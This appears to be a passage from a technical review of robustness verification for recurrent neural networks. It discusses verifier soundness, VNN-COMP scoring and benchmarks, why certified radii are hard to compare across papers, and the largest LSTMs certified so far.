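The two models can also differ in how their input is prepared. Prover's developers reduce recordings of spoken words from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second before cutting them into frames. A certificate covers changes to the original recording only if the verifier includes this reduction.

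Researchers sometimes simplify a model so that a verifier can handle it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several such test problems. One replaces a tree of small networks for database searches with a single larger network. Another uses an object detector with a much smaller core than the original. Proofs about these substitutes are useful for comparing verifiers, but they do not apply to the original systems.

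The remedy is to verify the exact model in use, with its number format, preprocessing and starting state. Developers have to repeat the verification whenever they retrain or convert the model. Exact verifiers for quantised networks exist, such as QVIP, but like other exact methods they are difficult to scale.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers, like other programs, can have bugs. To account for this risk, the yearly competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75 per cent of the time.

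The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to supply it. The organisers then run that input through a standard program and ignore the output the tool reported. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, this procedure misses a false proof, which then earns full points.

Two of the test problems in the 2025 competition have known answers:

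- SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. Every instance has one, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug.
- SAT ReLU turns 100 random logic puzzles into networks, using a construction inspired by that of Katz and colleagues. Half the puzzles have a solution, so the tests catch both false proofs and false counterexamples.

Neither problem includes a recurrent network, so neither tests the code that bounds gate products. Passing a test also cannot show that a program has no bugs.

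The choice of test inputs can also hide errors. If researchers first remove every input for which an attack finds an adversarial example, few of the remaining inputs can expose a faulty verifier. The competition's image-transformer problem has this weakness, as its proposers acknowledge. Shi and colleagues filtered their CIFAR-10 images for LSTMs in the same way, so those counts are also a poor test of soundness. By contrast, the competition's CIFAR-100 problem keeps inputs with known adversarial examples, about 18 per cent of the total, to expose false proofs.

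Any developer can test a certified radius by running an attack inside it. If even one attack changes the predicted class, the certificate is wrong. A comparison of this kind revealed the contradiction in RNN-Guard's results.

A stronger remedy is to prove that the verifier's own code is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for a certifier that accepts only feed-forward, fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, its certified accuracy is only 0.3 percentage points below the best unverified result of 95.7 per cent. But on the harder CIFAR-10 images, its results are about 30 points below those of the most advanced networks.

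Alternatively, an ordinary verifier can write down its proof for a small, separate program to check. For linear bounds, the proof would consist of the lines, planes and ranges, which the checker would not have to search for. An LSTM with 32 units and fourteen steps has 2,688 planes. With Prover's formulas, checking them all would take at most about 36,000 function evaluations, plus the back-substitution. The checker would need to run only at the search's final radius, and the checker's arithmetic would have to round outward.

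### Why radii from different papers rarely compare

Even correct certificates can be hard to compare because papers measure different things:

| Method | Frames that move | Norm | What the main results count |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | all | l1, l2 and l-infinity | average radius |
| Cert-RNN | one at a time | l-infinity | average of each input's smallest single-frame radius |
| Prover | all | l-infinity | share of correctly classified inputs certified at a fixed radius |
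| DeepPrism | all | l-infinity | inputs out of 100 certified at a fixed radius within a time limit |
| Lin and Hong's splitting | all | l2 | inputs recovered after the first proof fails |

Results can differ widely even when two papers use the same measure. For an LSTM with seven frames and 32 units, the Prover paper reports that single planes certify 56 per cent of the images, while the DeepPrism paper reports 14 out of 100 for the same method and network size. But the Prover result is for a radius of 0.010 and the DeepPrism result is for 0.012, and the two groups trained their networks separately. In the DeepPrism experiments, mixed planes on this kind of network certified 88 images at 0.008, 37 at 0.011 and 7 at 0.014, so the extra 0.002 could explain most of the difference.

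The certification rate also depends on which inputs a paper counts. At its quietest perturbation, Prover certified 75 per cent of the spoken-word recordings that the network classified correctly. Since the network's accuracy is 80 per cent, the same proofs cover about 60 per cent of all recordings.

The scale of the input matters for MNIST, as it does for the motion sensors. Many programs subtract the average from the pixels and divide by their standard deviation, which is about 0.31 when they range from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.012 after this step corresponds to 0.0037 on the original pixels.

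To make a radius usable, a report therefore has to state:

- the exact network, including its preprocessing, number format and starting state
- how the researchers chose the inputs, and whether they counted misclassified ones
- the sequence length, and whether any blank frames that pad a short sequence may move
- which frames may move, and whether ε limits each frame or the whole sequence
- the norm, and the units and scale of the input
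- whether the result covers every rival class or only one
- whether the radius is a proof, an estimate or a result with a stated confidence
- how the verifier handles rounding, and what time limit and search tolerance it used

The kind of guarantee a tool gives is not always obvious. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, samples inputs, refines the extreme outputs by local optimisation and can then report that a property holds without having proved it. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". Another entrant, NNV, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

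Comparing two verifiers requires the same network, inputs and radius, while comparing two networks requires the same verifier. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, provides the first kind of comparison. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition again used standard file formats and that the organisers ran every tool on standard hardware.

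### The largest networks so far

No single network holds the record for both length and width. These are among the largest for which verifiers have reported certificates:

| Network and method | Time steps | Hidden units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, pen strokes, Lin and Hong | 45 | 128 | splitting recovered 6 of 50 inputs with ReLU and 1 of 50 with tanh |
| LSTM, digit images, POPQORN | 14 | 32 | average l-infinity radius of 0.0099 |
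| LSTM, spoken digits, Prover | 14.7 on average | 32 in each of 2 layers | 86% of correctly classified inputs at −90 dB |
| LSTM, motion sensors, Prover | up to 6 seconds, in half-second windows | 256 in each of 4 layers | more inputs certified with mixed planes than with single ones |

The seven recoveries at 45 steps each certify an l2 radius of at least 0.005 per frame, the smallest value Lin and Hong tried. They show that a proof can succeed at this size, but not that it usually does.

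Longer input sequences limit certification more than wider layers do. With Prover's mixed planes, increasing the number of frames from four to seven lowered the share of inputs certified from 91 to 63 per cent, while widening the layers mainly increased certification time.

Special training makes it possible to certify longer sequences. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval bounds to train an LSTM that reads whole film reviews, and they certified 63 per cent of the reviews against word substitutions. The median review had 10^31 possible variants, and each word had at most eight substitutes, so at least 33 words could change in a typical review. Jacoby and colleagues used invariants to reach 180 steps, but on a small network. Randomised smoothing has no comparable size limit, but it certifies a smoothed classifier instead of the original network, and only with a stated confidence.

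For newer recurrent designs, such as the state-space model Mamba and the extended LSTM known as xLSTM, a search for certified radii found none.

None of the 25 test problems that Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 neural network verification competition contains a recurrent network. Two of the problems do start from sequences. One converts each sentence into 30 numbers and passes them to a small feed-forward network, and the other uses convolutional networks to predict the wear of aircraft parts from sensor readings. A search for recurrent problems in the 2026 competition found none, but this does not rule them out. Three of the 2025 entrants, α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT, are described as supporting recurrent networks. Of all the entrants, only PyRAT is also described as accounting for floating-point rounding.
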